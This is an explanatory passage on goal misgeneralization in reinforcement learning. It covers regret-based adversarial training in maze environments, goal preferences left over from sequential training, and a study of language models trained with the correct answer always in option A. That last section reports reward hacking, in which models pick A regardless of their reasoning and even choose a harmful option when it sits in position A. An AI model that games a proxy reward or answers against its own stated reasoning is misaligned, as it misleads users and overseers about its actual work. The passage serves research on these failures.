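Suppose the coin is worth one point, and the coin and the wall are in different places in 1 percent of training levels. Suppose also that the best policy always gets the coin, while an agent that heads for the wall misses it whenever the two are apart. The wall-seeking agent then has a regret of 0.01 in training, and passes if the tolerated regret is 0.02. In a set of levels where the coin and the wall are always apart, its regret is 1, although a real wall-seeker would do better because it would sometimes hit the coin by accident. If the coin and the wall had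 been apart in 3 percent of the training levels, the agent's training regret would have been 0.03 and it would have failed.

Theorem 1 shows only that a policy with the wrong goal can pass. A coin-seeker would pass too, and the theorem doesn't determine which of the two will result from training.

### Letting an adversary choose the levels

The alternative objective is *minimax expected regret*. An adversary sees the agent's policy and chooses the mixture of levels that gives that policy the highest expected regret. Training aims to find the policy with the lowest regret against this adversary. In the example, the adversary would choose only levels with the coin away from the wall. The wall-seeker's regret would then be 1, far above the tolerance of 0.02, while the coin-seeker's would still be 0.

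Theorem 2 generalizes this. If a policy is within ε of the best possible result against the adversary, its regret for the true goal in deployment is at most ε, however rare the distinguishing levels were in training. In Abdel Sadek and colleagues' setting, the agent can see which level it is in, so some policy is optimal in every level and the best result against the adversary is zero regret. A policy within ε of that has a regret of at most ε in any mixture of levels the adversary could choose, including the mixture it meets in deployment. If the agent sees only part of the environment, the bound has to allow for the regret that no policy could avoid.

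The adversary needs no information about the proxy goal, because it only searches for levels where the agent gets much less reward than it could. Regret also works better here than low reward, which can just mean that a level is hard. An adversary that minimized reward might keep choosing levels where no policy can get the coin, and Abdel Sadek and colleagues show that training against such an adversary can leave a wrong goal in place.

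This objective resembles the condition in Richens and Everitt's theorem, which also limits regret in the worst case. But Theorem 2 measures regret by the true goal, so it helps only developers who can supply that goal as a reward.

### Results in simulated mazes

Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested both objectives on a simulated mouse. During training, the cheese was usually in the top left corner of one maze and on a dish in another. In a third maze, the mouse collected keys to open chests, and usually found 3 keys and 10 chests. They then tested the mouse with the cheese away from the corner or the dish, or with 10 keys and 3 chests. They varied the share of distinguishing levels in training from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10, and also tried none.

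Ordinary training, which drew levels at random from this fixed mix, produced the wrong goal unless distinguishing levels were fairly common:

| Maze | Proxy goal | Share of distinguishing levels needed |
|---|---|---|
| Cheese in the corner | Go to the corner | About 10% |
| Cheese on a dish | Go to the dish | About 1% |
| Keys and chests | Collect keys | About 10% |

The regret-based methods generally needed fewer distinguishing levels. One stores the levels with the highest estimated regret and replays them. Another, ACCEL, also makes small edits to stored levels to create similar ones. With the cheese in the corner, every regret-based method worked when 1 percent of levels were distinguishing. The most successful was ACCEL with exact regrets, which a separate program calculated by solving each maze. It worked in all three environments even when only 1 level in 100,000 was distinguishing.

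Such a program is rarely available outside simple games. Without one, the methods estimated the best possible reward in a level from the highest reward the agent had earned there. This worked poorly in the keys-and-chests environment, where ACCEL with estimated regrets did worse than ordinary training. An agent in a maze with few chests is unlikely to earn a high reward by chance, so the methods underestimated both the best possible reward and the agent's regret.

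An adversary also can't replay a level it has never encountered. The replay method failed when distinguishing levels were too rare, and ACCEL's standard edits could not turn an ordinary level into a distinguishing one. When Abdel Sadek and colleagues allowed edits that could make this change, agents trained with ACCEL sometimes learned the intended goal even though the original mix contained no distinguishing levels.

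All of this assumes that the reward is correct in the rare levels. This is easy to ensure in a maze, where the cheese is worth one point wherever it is. In practice, designers write rewards with ordinary situations in mind, and Abdel Sadek and colleagues acknowledge that these rewards may be wrong in unusual situations. If they are, an adversary that seeks out unusual situations would train the agent on incorrect rewards.

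Armstrong and colleagues tried to avoid using rewards from the new levels. Their proprietary algorithm, ACE, used 50 CoinRun levels with the coin in random places to produce two candidate goals, which corresponded to getting the coin and reaching the right-hand end. A person could then choose between them by looking at two pictures. After further training on the chosen goal, the agent got the coin in 71.70 percent of levels, up from 59.13 percent. An agent that pursued the average of the two goals, with no help from a person, got it in 65.42 percent. These results come from one game in which two candidates were enough, and the algorithm still needed levels where the agent could reach the end without getting the coin.

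### Goals left over from earlier training

When the training reward fits several goals, the network's inductive biases and training history influence which one it acquires. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) studied this in 108 agents that learned to find colored shapes in mazes. Twelve agents trained on a single goal, such as a red cross, and the other 96 trained on one goal and then another. Each agent then chose between two objects in 276 test environments, one for every pair from a set of 24, with 100 runs per environment.

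Nothing in training had determined what an agent should do when it met, for example, a blue cross and a red ring. The agents' choices were nevertheless fairly consistent. Brown and Young gave each object a score for each agent and assumed that

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B))

Scores fitted to three-quarters of an agent's choices predicted which object the agent would choose more often in each remaining pair, and were right 89.73 percent of the time. This figure measures how consistent an agent's choices are with one another, since the scores came from its other choices and not from its training history.

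After the second stage of training, an agent still partly valued the features it had learned to pursue in the first, even if the second goal lacked them. If the two goals shared a feature, the agent valued that feature more and learned less about the new feature. Switching the order of the goals could therefore change the result considerably.

Brown and Young explain these patterns with a simple model of learning. Each feature has a value, and an object is worth the sum of the values of its features. Training raises the values of the goal's features until the goal is worth a certain amount, then stops. As an illustration, let that amount be 2, let all values start at zero, and suppose that every feature is equally easy to learn:

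| | Red | Cross | Ring |
|---|---|---|---|
| After training on a red cross | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| After further training on a red ring | 1.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| After training on a red ring only | 1 | 0 | 1 |

When the second stage begins, the agent already values the red ring at 1 because it is red. It has only 1 more to learn, which it divides between red and ring. It therefore ends up valuing crosses more than rings, although its most recent training rewarded only rings. If it later met a blue cross and a blue ring, it would tend to choose the cross.

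In the full model, some features can also be easier to learn than others, and training on one feature can affect the value of another. Brown and Young fitted the model's 57 parameters to 298 agents, including some that had trained with distracting objects in the maze. It predicted preferences from training history better than the alternatives they tried, and a version fitted only to agents with one stage of training also predicted the preferences of agents with two. However, an alternative that ignored the order of the stages did almost as well, so order explained little of the overall variation.

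Brown and Young's agents generalized more by shape than by color. Langosco and colleagues had found the opposite in a similar test. They trained an agent to reach a yellow line in a maze, then offered it a red line and a yellow gem, and it chose the gem, which matched the original color, 89 percent of the time. Neither choice is wrong in itself, since the reward in training fits both. Brown and Young used one kind of network and trained each agent only once, so developers can't assume that other systems will have the same preferences.

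### Language models that learn to answer A

Language models can also learn a proxy from correct rewards. In *Measuring Reward Hacking and Reasoning-Answer Decoupling Under Position-Confounded Optimization*, Mishra, Sandhu and Maniyar (2026) turned school math problems into four-option multiple-choice questions. They used reinforcement learning to train models from three families on 1,266 of these questions, always with the correct answer as option A. Every reward was accurate, but a model could earn it by solving the problem or by choosing A. No training question distinguished the two, so α was zero.

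The researchers then tested the models on 135 new questions with the correct answers in random positions. Qwen2.5-1.5B chose A 99 percent of the time and got 26 percent of the questions right, about the same as guessing. After training on the same questions with shuffled options, it got about 67 percent right. Llama 3.1-8B's accuracy fell from 82 to 31 percent. The larger Qwen2.5 models mostly kept solving the problems, although they had received the same rewards. Size did not reliably prevent the failure, since the Llama model was larger than one of these Qwen models.

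Some models that chose A had evidently worked out the right answer. The models had to write out their reasoning before choosing an option, and Mishra and colleagues counted how often the reasoning supported the correct answer but the choice was wrong. Another language model judged the reasoning, and the table gives the resulting rates. The last column shows the results after 200 more training steps with shuffled options.

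| Model | Trained with shuffled options | Trained with A always correct | After further training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 11% | 43% | 25% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 6% | 66% | 1% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 4% | 10% | 1% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 3% | 5% | 1% |
| Llama 3.1-8B | 2% | 29% | 11% |

A stricter check, which looked for the correct number in the reasoning, gave lower rates, including 19 percent instead of 66 for Qwen2.5-3B. The size of the effect is therefore uncertain, but by both measures training made this mismatch much more common in that model. The reward depended only on the format of the response and the chosen option, so training never penalized a model for choosing an option that didn't match its reasoning.

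"Choose A" is a very simple goal that could also be called a habit, but the results for Qwen2.5-3B still fit Shah and colleagues' definition well. The model could solve many of the problems, but its choices consistently served a different goal, and a little further training restored the intended behavior.

The habit of choosing A also spread to subjects other than math. On 50 questions about topics such as biology and logic, Qwen2.5-1.5B chose A 77 percent of the time, compared with 27 percent after training with shuffled options. Mishra and colleagues also gave the model a choice between a harmful option and honest work, and sampled its answer 50 times for each order of the options. It chose the harmful option 84 percent of the time when that was option A and never when it was option B, so it was choosing by position rather than from a preference for harm. Further training with shuffled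 options didn't always remove the habit outside math, and in two of three runs the model still chose A on about 84 percent of those questions.
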